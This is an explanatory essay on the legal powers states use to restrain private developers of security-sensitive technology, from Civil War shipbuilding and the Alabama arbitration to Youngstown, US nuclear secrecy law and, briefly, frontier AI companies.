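# State powers to restrain private developers of technologies with security implications

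## Why governments restrain private firms, and with which powers

Governments have legal powers over private companies whose products or conduct affect war and national security. Officials can forbid a shipyard to deliver a warship, require a rocket company to apply for permission before launching, stop a chip maker from selling abroad, or order a factory to fill military contracts first. Governments developed most of these powers for physical goods. In 2026 the US government applied several of them to companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

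Private firms have long mattered in war. Kris (2026), in *Non-State Entities and National Security*, cites the British East India Company and the privateers of the American Revolution. On his account, governments played a key part in developing radar, microelectronics, satellite navigation and the internet in the twentieth century, but companies now often lead in advanced chips, cloud computing, biometrics and autonomous systems. Kris admits that this shift can be overstated, since DuPont invented the Teflon used in the Apollo programme and states are probably still ahead in cryptography. He also describes a move from products to services. A company that sold a tank had little say in how the army used it, but a company that runs a satellite network for an army operates it throughout the war and can change the terms or stop the service. Ukraine's military command depends on Starlink, the satellite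 internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and Musk has limited how states may use it.

This may not give companies the upper hand. In *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, the law professor Daugirdas argues that states admit private actors to international bodies and can also remove them. At the World Health Organization, for example, developing countries led the push for rules on dealings with outside funders when the Gates Foundation had become the second-largest contributor. This is decent evidence that states can recover control of an institution, but weaker evidence that they can restrain a firm whose technology they need and cannot build themselves, because excluding the firm would mean going without the technology.

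### Four routes into conflict

A firm can drag its government into a conflict in four ways, and some leave the government much more time to act than others.

The oldest reason governments restrain private firms is that when a company sells weapons to one side in a war, the other side blames the seller's government. British shipyards built cruisers for the Confederacy in the American Civil War, and an arbitration tribunal in Geneva later ordered Britain to pay for the damage. In such cases officials at least have a visible object they can seize before its delivery date.

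Even in peacetime, a firm can spread a capability by selling or publishing something that strengthens whoever acquires it, enemies included. In the 1990s, American officials worried that foreign governments could use encryption software to keep US agencies from reading their messages. Nobody can recall such technology once it is released, so governments have to restrain the firm before then.

A firm may also act on foreign territory or in foreign computers itself. Kris reports that Google has launched a unit to disrupt hostile hackers, which the company describes as defensive. If a firm went further and broke into servers abroad, the target state would not know whether the firm's government had sent it, and might have to guess quickly.

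A government may also restrain a firm because it is building something a rival state fears, though the firm has harmed nobody and may have broken no law. The rival may conclude that it will be at the owner's mercy once the technology works, and consider preventive war, which means attacking another state to stop it from becoming stronger later, when that state is not about to attack. Some strategists now make this argument about advanced AI. In this case, restraint by the home government helps only if the rival can see it and believes in it, which is harder to achieve than stopping a ship.

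### Six kinds of power

Prohibition and licensing restrain a firm earliest. A legislature can ban an activity outright or ban it for anyone without a licence. Licensing gives officials a lot of information, because a company has to describe its plans before it acts, and it lets them attach conditions such as inspections or a veto over particular customers. But both powers require a statute, and legislatures rarely write one for a technology that does not exist yet.

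Secrecy rules restrict what people may disclose. The strictest American example is Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material, which is secret from the moment it is created, even if its creator has never worked for the government. Officials can also ask a court for a prior restraint, a government order that forbids publication before it happens. These measures work only while few people know the information.

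An export control bars a firm from sending goods, software or technical information to foreign places or persons without a licence. The firm can still do business at home, which makes the power politically easier to use than a ban. Export controls can also apply inside the country. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its California office, US law treats this as a deemed export to the engineer's home country. The US Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public rulemaking, by sending it an "is informed" letter.

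While some powers let a government stop a firm's activities, compulsion lets it order the firm to produce, supply or do something. The main American statute for compulsion is the Defense Production Act of 1950. In a seizure, the government goes further and takes over the plant. Officials use these powers when they fear that a firm will withhold what it makes.

A government can put financial pressure on a company by excluding it from government business. It can refuse to buy the company's products and forbid its contractors to use them. In the United States, a supply-chain-risk designation excludes a supplier from specified government procurement on security grounds. The Defense Department applied one in March 2026 to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, after the company barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Governments also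 screen investment, so that a foreign buyer cannot acquire a sensitive firm without approval. Kris suggests that the US committee responsible for this screening could also review some domestic mergers. Exclusion can protect the government's own systems and punish a company, but by itself it does not halt a technology, because the company can still make its product and sell it to other customers.

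Officials use informal pressure to get what they want from firms without a legal order, for example through a telephone call, a hint of an investigation or the prospect of a contract. Kris describes the current US government as the leader among Western democracies in using such pressure. He cites reports that it has taken revenue shares and equity stakes in key firms, threatened broadcasters with the loss of their licences, and used its regulatory and enforcement powers for allies and against opponents. He writes that such bargaining has sometimes replaced legislation. Informal pressure appeals to officials because it is fast, needs no vote, and leaves courts with nothing to review if the firm gives way. To counter this, Kris proposes public reporting of large side-deals between government and firms, and a new right for victims of coercion to sue in federal court.

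### What a state owes for private conduct

Foreign governments care about these powers because a state that does not use them may be legally responsible for the result. Responsibility depends first on whether an act counts as the state's own and whether it broke an obligation the state owed. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility.

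Attribution rules determine when a private act counts as an act of a state. A company's conduct does not become the state's merely because the company is registered there, has its factory there, or is owned by the state. If a state oil company takes someone's property, for example, the taking is not attributed to the state unless the company was exercising public powers or the government used its control of the company to bring the taking about.

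Article 8 makes an exception for private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct the other state complains of. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, applied a strict version of this test in 1986 to the contras, rebels whom the United States funded and supplied against the government of Nicaragua. The court held the United States responsible for its own support but did not treat the rebels' abuses in general as American acts, because there was no proof that Washington had effective control of the operations in which they took place. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, although it was deciding a different question, whether a war counted as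 international. Even the looser test requires more than money and equipment, so a government does not become responsible for everything a firm does by buying from it or subsidising it.

The closer a government comes to running a firm through the powers described above, the more of the firm's conduct counts as the government's own. Ordering a firm to carry out a particular operation abroad almost certainly has this effect, while refusing it a license does not.

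Under Article 11 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, a private act becomes an act of the state if, and to the extent that, the state later acknowledges it and adopts it as its own. Expressing approval is not enough. The standard example is the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. When militants first took the building, the seizure was not an act of Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue in order to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities complied. The International Court of Justice held that this decision turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state.

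However, Iran was already in breach on another ground before Khomeini spoke, because its authorities had failed to protect the embassy. Lawyers call this the duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop private persons on its territory from harming other states. The state is responsible for its own failure to prevent the private act or respond to it afterwards, not for the act itself.

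*The Corfu Channel Case* (International Court of Justice, 1949) is the leading judgment on harm that starts from a state's territory. On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed through a strait between Corfu and the Albanian coast, along a channel the British navy had swept for mines two years earlier and checked since. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters, and the destroyer *Volage* struck another while towing her. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same channel.

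Britain claimed that Albania had laid the mines, or had at least connived with Yugoslavia to have Yugoslav ships lay them. The judges found no adequate proof of either claim, and who laid the mines remained unknown. A former Yugoslav officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers, but the court held that so grave a charge against a state required more certainty than his testimony provided.

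Albania still lost. The judges held that control over territory does not prove that a government knew everything that happened there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But because the injured state usually cannot collect evidence inside another country, it may rely on inferences that leave no room for reasonable doubt. Here the evidence of knowledge was strong. Albania had watched the strait so closely that its batteries had fired towards British cruisers in May. When Britain found the minefield, Albania complained about the British sweep but not about the mines. The court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers had needed at least two hours and had at one point been only about 500 metres from the shore. The experts also sent an unlit boat past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, and the observers saw and heard it clearly.

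The International Court of Justice held that Albania had a duty to warn ships because it knew about the mines. The court derived this duty partly from every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of others. A lookout reported the squadron at about one o'clock, and *Saumarez* hit a mine at about seven minutes to three. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, the assumption most favorable to Albania, its officers had nearly two hours to signal, and they did nothing. The judges called these failures "grave omissions" and held Albania liable to pay compensation. The vote was eleven to five, according to the court's own summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949).

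The judges also found unanimously that Britain's minesweeping in Albanian waters that November had violated Albanian sovereignty. A state harmed by its neighbour's neglect can thus claim compensation, but it has no general permission to enter the neighbour's territory and fix the problem itself.

The case is a limited precedent for restraining companies because it concerned mines of unknown origin and a government that knew about them. It does not settle how hard a government must look for dangers it has not noticed. Nor do the Commission's articles, which leave the standard of care to each particular obligation. Under Article 3, however, a state cannot use its own law as a defence, so the lack of a statute allowing it to stop a firm does not reduce its liability to an injured neighbour.

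### Youngstown and the limits at home

The same gap in the statutes can lead a domestic court to rule for the firm. The classic American precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. et al. v. Sawyer* (1952), which arose from a labour dispute during the Korean War. Steel companies and their workers had failed to agree on a new contract in late 1951. President Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board, but its report did not produce a settlement, and the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. Because nearly every weapon contained steel, Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, a few hours before the deadline to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The company presidents were to stay on as managers for the United States.

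Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. On 2 June, less than eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled against the president by six votes to three.

Justice Black's opinion for the court held that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act gave him that power. Two statutes permitted seizures on certain conditions, but the government conceded that it had not met them, and it described the seizure procedure in the Defense Production Act as too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress had also considered allowing emergency seizures in labour disputes in 1947 and voted against it. Black found no such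 power in the Constitution either, because commanding the armed forces does not include taking private property at home to keep production going, and executing laws does not include making them. The court rejected the government's argument that the companies should wait and claim compensation later, because earlier cases cast doubt on whether an owner could recover for an unlawful taking, and because the damage to a running business would be hard to measure.

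Later lawyers have made more use of a concurring opinion. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, wrote as a man who had himself advised a president, and he distrusted tidy doctrine on the subject. He sorted presidential acts into three categories according to what Congress had done:

- Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its height, since he has his own authority and whatever Congress can delegate.
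- Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the answer is likely to depend on events more than on theory.
- The act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on such constitutional powers as Congress cannot touch.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. Congress had legislated on the seizure of property and chosen other methods, so its silence in April 1952 did not leave Truman free to act. He also had a lawful alternative. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that the Taft–Hartley Act, which Congress had passed over his veto, let him order the strikers back to work for eighty days. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* traces the influence of the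 three categories from the Nixon era to the War on Terror.

In *Youngstown*, the president's seizure of steel mills failed because he had acted without Congress, and a real emergency did not make up for the missing statute. The justices did not rule out all such seizures, and Black thought it beyond question that Congress could authorise them. An American court reviewing any order to a private firm will therefore look for the statute behind it and ask whether Congress has already chosen another method.

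Officials face further limits even when a statute authorizes them to act. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property for public use. The First Amendment sets a heavy presumption against prior restraints on speech, which matters for any technology that consists largely of text or code. Due process generally entitles a firm to notice and a chance to respond, and courts can set aside agency decisions that lack reasons. Informal pressure avoids most of these limits unless a firm is willing to sue over a request that officials may deny having made.

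### Questions for comparing cases

We can compare governments' attempts to restrain businesses as different as a Victorian shipyard and an AI company by asking the same six questions about each.

- What did officials fear? A government that fears a firm's product wants it stopped, while one that fears a firm's refusal wants it to keep supplying.
- Which power did they use, and did a statute support it?
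- At what stage of the technology did they act? An order that works on a single prototype may be useless once there are a thousand copies.
- Who reviewed the decision? The steel companies had a Supreme Court ruling within eight weeks. A firm that yields to a telephone call gets no ruling at all.
- Did it work? A firm's obedience is poor evidence of this if a competitor abroad went on to supply the same thing.
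- What did it cost, and who paid? The bill can be very large. When the Chinese government cracked down on its own digital platforms in 2021, Daugirdas notes, Chinese technology companies lost a trillion dollars of market value.

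## British shipyards and nineteenth-century neutrality law

In the nineteenth century a neutral country could let its citizens sell weapons to both sides in a war, but it could not let them launch an attack from its territory. Governments argued for decades about how to distinguish the two. The United States faced this question in 1837 as the neutral neighbour of a rebellion in Canada, and again twenty-five years later as the injured party, when British yards were building warships for the Confederacy.

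### The *Caroline* and the Act of 1838

In December 1837 a rising against the colonial government of Upper Canada failed, and its leader, William Lyon Mackenzie, fled to Buffalo, New York. He and his followers occupied Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. American sympathisers joined them with weapons and food, and a small private steamer, the *Caroline*, began carrying men and supplies to the island. On the night of 29 December a British force rowed to the American shore, drove the crew off the ship, set it on fire and let it drift towards the falls. One American died in the raid.

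Britain and the United States disputed the raid for years. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence so urgent that it left no time for deliberation. International lawyers still cite his test when a state uses force before an attack has reached it. The raid also showed the US government that the actions of its citizens could bring foreign troops onto American soil.

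Congress had made it a crime in 1794 to fit out a warship or start a military expedition against a country at peace with the United States, and it replaced that statute with a broader one in 1818. The newer law let customs officers detain a ship built for war that was about to sail with a cargo of arms, but not a river steamer or a wagonload of muskets near the land border. A week after the raid, President Van Buren told Congress that he could punish these expeditions afterwards but often could not prevent them, even with ample evidence of what people intended.

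The U.S. Congress filled this gap on 10 March 1838 with a supplement to the Act of 1818 that let officers act before an expedition set out. It required customs officers and marshals to seize any vessel, vehicle or arms about to cross the frontier if there was "probable cause to believe" that the owners meant to use them in a military expedition against a neighbouring country.

Congress carefully limited the power to seize property. An officer who seized property had to obtain a judge's warrant, based on sworn evidence, within ten days or give the property back. The owner could petition a court, where a jury would decide disputed facts. After three months, the owner could recover the property by posting a bond for twice its value. The law exempted the arms trade by sea and expired after two years.

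In September 1861, five months into the Civil War, Secretary of State William Seward held this statute up to Britain as a model. In a letter included in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of correspondence and documents*, he asked Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, to remind the foreign secretary, Lord Russell, that the Act had "effectually prevented" Americans from intervening in Canada. This was an exaggeration, since armed bands crossed from New York in November 1838 and from Detroit in December, months after the Act took effect, and fought battles in Canada. The power to seize arms at the border made raids harder to organise, but it depended on officers finding the arms.

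### How the *Alabama* got away

Britain's Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 forbade anyone in the kingdom to "equip, furnish, fit out, or arm" a ship without a royal licence if they intended a foreign power to use it in war against a state at peace with Britain, but it did not mention building ships.

Lawyers told James Bulloch, the Confederate navy's agent in Liverpool, that building a ship in Britain was no offence, whatever the buyer planned to do with it, so long as nobody armed it within British territory. Bulloch therefore had the Laird yard at Birkenhead, across the river from Liverpool, build a fast wooden cruiser under the yard number 290. He bought the guns and ammunition separately and sent them out in other ships.

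Thomas Dudley, the American consul in Liverpool, had little doubt who the customer was and collected statements from sailors and dock workers. Adams passed the first evidence to Russell in June 1862. According to *English Neutrality*, an American pamphlet of the war years, British officials declined to act without more proof, then rejected new sworn statements because of a defect in their form. The Americans also consulted an English barrister, Robert Collier, who thought it hard to imagine a stronger case. He wrote that the Act was "little better than a dead letter" if officials did not enforce it this time.

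The delay was real, although Collier's clients were paying him and the pamphlet was partisan. Corrected statements reached Russell on 23 July, and he referred them to the government's law officers. The file went first to the Queen's Advocate, Sir John Harding, who had suffered a mental breakdown and left it unread for several days. His colleagues advised on 29 July that customs should seize the ship. That morning she left Liverpool on what her builders described as a trial trip, with guests on board to make it look like one. The guests returned by tug, and the ship spent more than a day off the Welsh coast taking on crew. She sailed before anyone carried out the order.

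The ship that became the Confederate cruiser *Alabama* met two vessels from Britain, the *Agrippina* and the *Bahama*, near Terceira in the Azores. They carried her guns and stores, and she entered Confederate service there. She took more than sixty American merchant ships before a US warship sank her off Cherbourg in June 1864.

### The *Alexandra* and the Laird rams

The government moved earlier the next time. In April 1863 customs officers in Liverpool seized the *Alexandra*, a small unfinished steamer that looked like a gunboat. According to Hansard's report of a Commons debate on 24 April, the mayor would not let the builders' solicitors inspect the witness statements in the case without the home secretary's consent. Officials also refused permission to continue work on the ship.

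At the trial in June, the judge, Chief Baron Pollock, told the jury that a shipbuilder could sell to a country at war just as a gunmaker could. In his view, "equip", "furnish" and "fit out" in the Act of 1819 meant much the same as "arm", and nobody had armed the *Alexandra* in Liverpool. The jury found for the owners. The Crown's appeals failed, largely on procedural grounds, and it had to release the ship in 1864 and pay costs and damages. Still, the seizure had kept her from the Confederates for about a year.

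Meanwhile the Laird yard was completing two much more dangerous vessels for Bulloch, ironclads with gun turrets and iron rams for piercing wooden hulls. American officials feared they could break the blockade of the southern ports. After the *Alexandra* verdict, the British government had reason to think it would lose in court again. Bulloch had also transferred the contract to a French firm, which claimed to be buying the ships for the ruler of Egypt.

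On 1 September 1863 Russell told Adams that he lacked the evidence to interfere. By 3 September he had changed his mind and ordered officials to stop the rams from leaving. He told the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, that the solicitor general supported the step as policy, though not as strict law. On 5 September Adams answered Russell's earlier refusal with a letter that became famous, writing that if the ships sailed, it would be superfluous to point out that "this is war". The letter came too late to cause the decision, but Adams had been protesting all summer, so American pressure surely mattered.

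Officials formally seized both ships in October. In 1864 the Crown avoided a trial by buying them for the Royal Navy at a price of roughly £220,000. The purchase compensated the firm and kept the ironclads from the Confederacy. No court ever ruled on whether the detention was lawful.

### The Act of 1870

Parliament rewrote the statute in August 1870, a few weeks after France and Prussia went to war and became possible new customers for British shipyards. The *Foreign Enlistment Act 1870* addresses the problems of the 1860s almost one by one.

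| Difficulty in the 1860s | Provision in the Act of 1870 |
|---|---|
| The 1819 Act did not mention building. | Section 8 made it an offence to build a ship for the forces of a foreign state at war with a friendly one, or even to agree to build it. |
| The *Alabama* left unarmed and received her guns abroad. | Section 8 also made it an offence to despatch such a ship, whether or not she carried guns. |
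| The Crown had to prove intent. | Under section 8, "reasonable cause to believe" that the ship would enter a belligerent's service was enough. |
| Agents and intermediaries hid the real customer. | Section 9 put the burden on the builder to prove ignorance once a belligerent that had ordered, received or paid for a ship was using her in its forces. |
| A jury freed the *Alexandra*. | Section 19 sent forfeiture cases to the Court of Admiralty, where a judge sat without a jury. |
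| Officials waited for proof while the ship prepared to sail. | Section 23 let a minister detain her on reasonable suspicion. |

Parliament also overrode Pollock's reading of "equip". The new definition, which the NZ Gazette reprinted for the colony in *The Foreign Enlistment Act, 1870*, covered tackle, furniture, provisions and anything else that helped to fit a ship for the sea. A shipyard could therefore no longer defend itself by showing that it had installed no guns.

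Section 23 did the most to change the position of a hesitant official. It allowed the secretary of state to issue a warrant on "reasonable and probable cause" for believing that someone was building or equipping a ship unlawfully and was about to take her abroad. Officers could then seize and search her. The owner could apply to the Court of Admiralty for her release, but had to satisfy the court that she was not being built, equipped or sent abroad unlawfully. If the owner failed, the ship remained detained until the government released her or the court accepted security that she would not serve a belligerent.

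In return, if the court found no reasonable cause for the detention, it could order the Treasury to pay the owner's costs and damages. Without that provision, a minister who stopped an innocent ship could have ruined its builder for the sake of a foreign country's war. Parliament also protected builders who had agreed to build a warship before the fighting started. They could avoid the penalties for building and equipping it by notifying the government at once and giving security that the ship would stay in Britain until the war ended, unless the Crown licensed its release.

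The offences in section 8 carried up to two years in prison and forfeiture of the ship. But the section applied only when the customer was at war with a state friendly to Britain, so in peacetime a yard could sell a warship to almost anyone. The Act also did not restrict ordinary exports of rifles and powder.

### The Geneva arbitration

The new Act did nothing for the Americans whose ships the *Alabama* had burned. In the Treaty of Washington of May 1871, Britain and the United States agreed to send their claims to five arbitrators, and to have them judge Britain's wartime conduct by three rules. A neutral government must:

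- use due diligence to prevent anyone from fitting out or arming a ship in its territory when it has reasonable ground to believe that she will make war on a friendly power, and to prevent such a ship from leaving if someone has specially adapted her for war there;
- not let a belligerent use its ports or waters as a base for naval operations, or to renew or increase its military supplies or recruit men;
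- use due diligence in its own ports, and over everyone in its jurisdiction, to prevent breaches of these duties.

The tribunal met in Geneva. Adams was the American arbitrator, and Sir Alexander Cockburn, the Lord Chief Justice of England, was the British one. Italy, Switzerland and Brazil each named one of the other three.

The arbitrators' award of 14 September 1872, as printed in The London Gazette two days later, treated each ship separately. All five arbitrators held that Britain had failed in its duty over the *Alabama*. Britain had been warned while the ship was being built but took no effective measures in time, and its order to detain the ship came too late to carry out. British colonies then repeatedly admitted the ship to their ports.

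Four of the five arbitrators also found against Britain over the *Florida*, another Liverpool cruiser. A British court at Nassau had examined the ship in 1862 and released her, but the majority held that the acquittal did not relieve Britain of responsibility under international law. The arbitrators unanimously excused Britain for the departure of the *Shenandoah*, which had left London as a merchant ship and become a cruiser near Madeira. But they held Britain liable, by three votes to two, for everything the ship did after leaving Melbourne in February 1865, because the authorities there had negligently let her recruit men in secret.

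Britain won on other points. The arbitrators unanimously cleared it of responsibility for five more cruisers and refused compensation for lost future earnings. A majority rejected the claim for the US Navy's costs in chasing the raiders. The United States had also sought damages for prolonging the war, but that claim had dropped out of the case before the award. By four votes to one, the tribunal ordered Britain to pay 15.5 million dollars in gold.

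The arbitrators' reading of due diligence has outlasted the rest of the award. They held that a neutral must exercise due diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure to do so would create for either belligerent. A government therefore owes more care over a fast cruiser that could destroy a merchant fleet than over a cargo of boots. The arbitrators also held that Britain could not excuse itself by pleading insufficient legal powers, a principle that survives in the law of state responsibility.

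At the hearings, American counsel had argued that the Crown could have stopped the ships under its prerogative, the authority it holds without an act of Parliament, while British counsel treated the Foreign Enlistment Act as the only basis for action. In the transcript in The London Gazette, Cockburn interrupts to ask whether the American speaker is really advancing this argument "as a lawyer". On the majority's approach, Britain was liable whether or not the Crown had this prerogative power. The Crown, which had already lost at home for seizing the *Alexandra*, therefore lost at Geneva for letting the *Alabama* go.

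### British objections

Cockburn agreed that Britain should pay for the *Alabama*, but he refused to sign the award. In his dissent, which The London Gazette published on 24 September, he complained that the treaty held Britain to rules that had not existed during the war. Britain had denied in the treaty itself that the rules had been international law in the 1860s, but consented to them for the sake of friendly relations.

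Cockburn also called due diligence a "vague and uncertain" term, and regretted that the negotiators had left the tribunal to define it. In his view, a government answers for its subjects' breaches of neutrality only when it can reasonably be expected to prevent them. He thought it could be expected to stop an expedition that leaves openly, but not everything that people do in secret, as long as it had been properly watchful. He also distinguished a state that arms a belligerent in order to help it from a merchant who sells to either side for profit. He argued that neutral merchants had always been free to trade and should not lose their living because of a war they had no part in.

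The complaint is right that the treaty applied rules retroactively, but its claim of injustice is weaker because Britain had benefited from a similar principle. *English Neutrality* points out that in the 1790s the United States undertook to compensate Britain for losses caused by armed ships fitted out in American ports. Britain also had a selfish reason to accept the rules. The Spectator explained on 28 September 1872 that by paying for past losses, Britain secured an American promise to observe the same rules in future, which the magazine compared to insurance. Britain had the world's largest merchant fleet, so it had more to fear than anyone from cruisers built in neutral yards.

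*The Spectator* accused Cockburn of applying the new rules in name while demanding only the lower level of care that officials had thought sufficient at the time. It thought the case of the *Florida* showed the difference between the two standards. Cockburn conceded that justice had failed at Nassau, and the magazine replied that a governor who took the duty seriously would have appealed and held the ship in the meantime.

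But the magazine found one of Cockburn's arguments unanswerable. The majority had blamed Britain for not seizing the cruisers when they later returned to British ports as commissioned Confederate warships. Britain had given the Confederates no notice that it would do this, and Cockburn noted that the United States had apparently never asked for it during the war. Admitting a belligerent's warship on the usual terms and then seizing her would have been a breach of faith with that belligerent.

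The more lasting problem was the vagueness of the legal standard, which required care in proportion to risk. The *Alabama* was an easy case, since Britain had specific warnings about a single ship in a known dock. The close vote on the *Shenandoah* suggests that the standard gives officials much less guidance when a ship looks like an ordinary merchant vessel. Lawyers now disagree about how far neutrality law still binds states. Tang (2026) argues in *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective* that it still binds them, and that in some cases it covers cyber defence intelligence shared by private actors.

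### The price of acting before proof

Britain stopped the rams because Russell was willing to detain them before he could prove anything. With the *Alabama*, officials had waited until they had enough evidence to prosecute, and a builder who knows the law works this way only has to finish the ship before officials finish gathering evidence. British taxpayers bore the indemnity of about £3.2 million at the gold value of the two currencies, some fourteen times the price of the rams. The government never prosecuted the Lairds, who kept what Bulloch had paid them.

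The new policy deserves only part of the credit. By September 1863 the Confederacy had lost at Gettysburg and Vicksburg, so Britain risked less by offending it, and Adams had made the consequences of offending the Union very plain. The Confederacy also kept trying to acquire ships after the detention. Bulloch had already ordered some in France, and in 1864 he obtained the *Shenandoah* by buying a merchant vessel that the authorities in London had little reason to stop.

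Detention worked against the rams partly because an ironclad took more than a year to build, could hardly pass for anything else, and sat in a dock where a customs officer could board it. A minister could hesitate for months and still act in time, and if he turned out to be wrong, he could return the ship and pay for the delay.

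## Nuclear technology in private hands

After Hiroshima, the US Congress thought it far too risky to intervene only when a product was nearly finished, as a British minister could in the 1860s by sending customs officers to the dock where an ironclad was being built. In 1946 it reserved the production of bomb material for the government and put the knowledge behind it under secrecy rules that applied to everyone. This is probably the heaviest restraint that American peacetime law has placed on private developers.

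### The Act of 1946

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The usual kinds are plutonium, which reactors produce, and uranium enriched to contain a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of that isotope, and enrichment was slow and extremely expensive in the 1940s.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material in the country, including any produced later. The Commission also became the only lawful owner of plants that produced it, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Private persons needed permission to possess, transfer, import or export fissile material, and they could not take part in producing it abroad. Researchers and hospitals could borrow some, but never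 enough for a weapon.

The controls began with mining. Ore in the ground could remain privately owned, but once it was mined, nobody could transfer or export it without a licence, except in unimportant quantities. The Commission could demand reports, requisition supplies and inspect land for deposits without the owner's consent. Anyone who wanted to build a bomb therefore needed material that the government either owned or licensed.

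The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 promised compensation to private owners, but this cost less than might be expected because there were few of them. The Manhattan Project, the army's wartime bomb programme, had built most of the industry with public money. A legislature that wanted to take over an established private industry would have to pay much more.

The rules on information went further than the rules on property. Restricted Data covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using it to generate power, unless the Commission had cleared it for publication. A person who disclosed Restricted Data with reason to believe it would help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison, and a jury could recommend death for someone who intended to injure the United States. Inventors had sixty days to report any discovery useful for making fissile material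 or using it in weapons, unless they described it in a patent application. Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for those purposes.

*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the Act's secrecy rules, describes the Act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. But physicists had started keeping nuclear secrets before the government asked them to. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, urged colleagues in America, Britain and France to withhold papers on fission. In April 1940 a US admiral told the scientists that they could censor themselves as they saw fit and that the government would do nothing. By June they had a committee reviewing papers before publication.

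One of the papers they withheld showed that graphite worked well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. This was perhaps the best result voluntary secrecy has produced, though it depended on a small group of people who mostly knew each other and feared the same enemy. Even so, a Russian physicist noticed that American journals had stopped printing articles on the subject and guessed the reason.

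It was less clear whether the Act bound an inventor who had never dealt with the government. A U.S. congressional committee traced the question in a 1980 report on government secrecy. In 1947 the attorney general told the Commission that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover private work. He admitted that doubts remained and suggested adding "whatever the source or origin" to the definition of Restricted Data. The Commission forwarded his letter to Congress, which did not change the text. For the next decade the question hardly arose, because companies that handled Restricted Data did so under government contracts with secrecy clauses.

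### Licensed reactors and private fuel

By 1953 American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs. President Eisenhower asked Congress to relax restrictions it had designed for an American monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms build and own reactors under licence, although the government still owned the fuel. It also gave firms access to some Restricted Data if they accepted the Atomic Energy Commission's security rules.

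Congress ended mandatory government ownership of special nuclear material in August 1964. Statutory notes reprinted by CustomsMobile show that it struck out its earlier finding that national defence required government title to all such material. The same law provided that private ownership would not affect the government's powers of control and regulation. Congress had evidently decided that it could control the material through licensing without owning it. A utility could now own its uranium, but it still needed permission to hold, move or sell it.

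The US government was more cautious about enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Back to the future*, enrichment was still the only part of the fuel cycle in government hands in 1992, when Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation to run the business commercially and then sell it to private investors.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 left the secrecy rules almost unchanged, and the 1980 congressional report collects complaints about them. In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a committee of New York lawyers, wanted atomic information to be "born free" unless it fell into a category listed by Congress or the Commission showed a reason to withhold it. An expert panel recommended in 1956 that automatic secrecy should apply only to weapons. A year later, the engineering professor V. Lawrence Parsegian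 argued that the rules produced few patentable ideas because they left reactor design to a small, favoured group. The patent lawyer Theodore Kenyon complained that outsiders could not tell what was secret, so they dared to publish only outdated information.

The Commission replied that much atomic information was unclassified from the start, since new work in a field it had already declassified was not secret. It also feared that the panel's plan would give the military control over decisions about reactor technology. The critics relied more on testimony than on measurement, and some had a professional interest in looser rules. But the Commission's own director of classification had conceded in 1953 that it was pointless to withhold reactor data that other countries had already published.

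### Private companies and the gas centrifuge

The attorney general's old problem became practical in 1960, when several American companies began to explore the gas centrifuge. The machine spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Engineers link many machines into a cascade, which enriches the gas a little more at each stage.

The US government enriched its uranium by gaseous diffusion, in plants that needed hundreds or even thousands of megawatts. In February 1960, Union Carbide, the contractor that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, calculated that a small centrifuge plant would need about four. According to a summary of its report by the National Security Archive (2012), the company concluded that a modest building could hold enough centrifuges for a few bombs and that foreign intelligence would struggle to find it. Union Carbide thought a country like West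 Germany or Sweden could produce bomb material in about five years, Israel or Brazil in six and a half, and Egypt or Cuba in eight with foreign help. It also admitted that it knew of nobody who had successfully run even two linked centrifuges.

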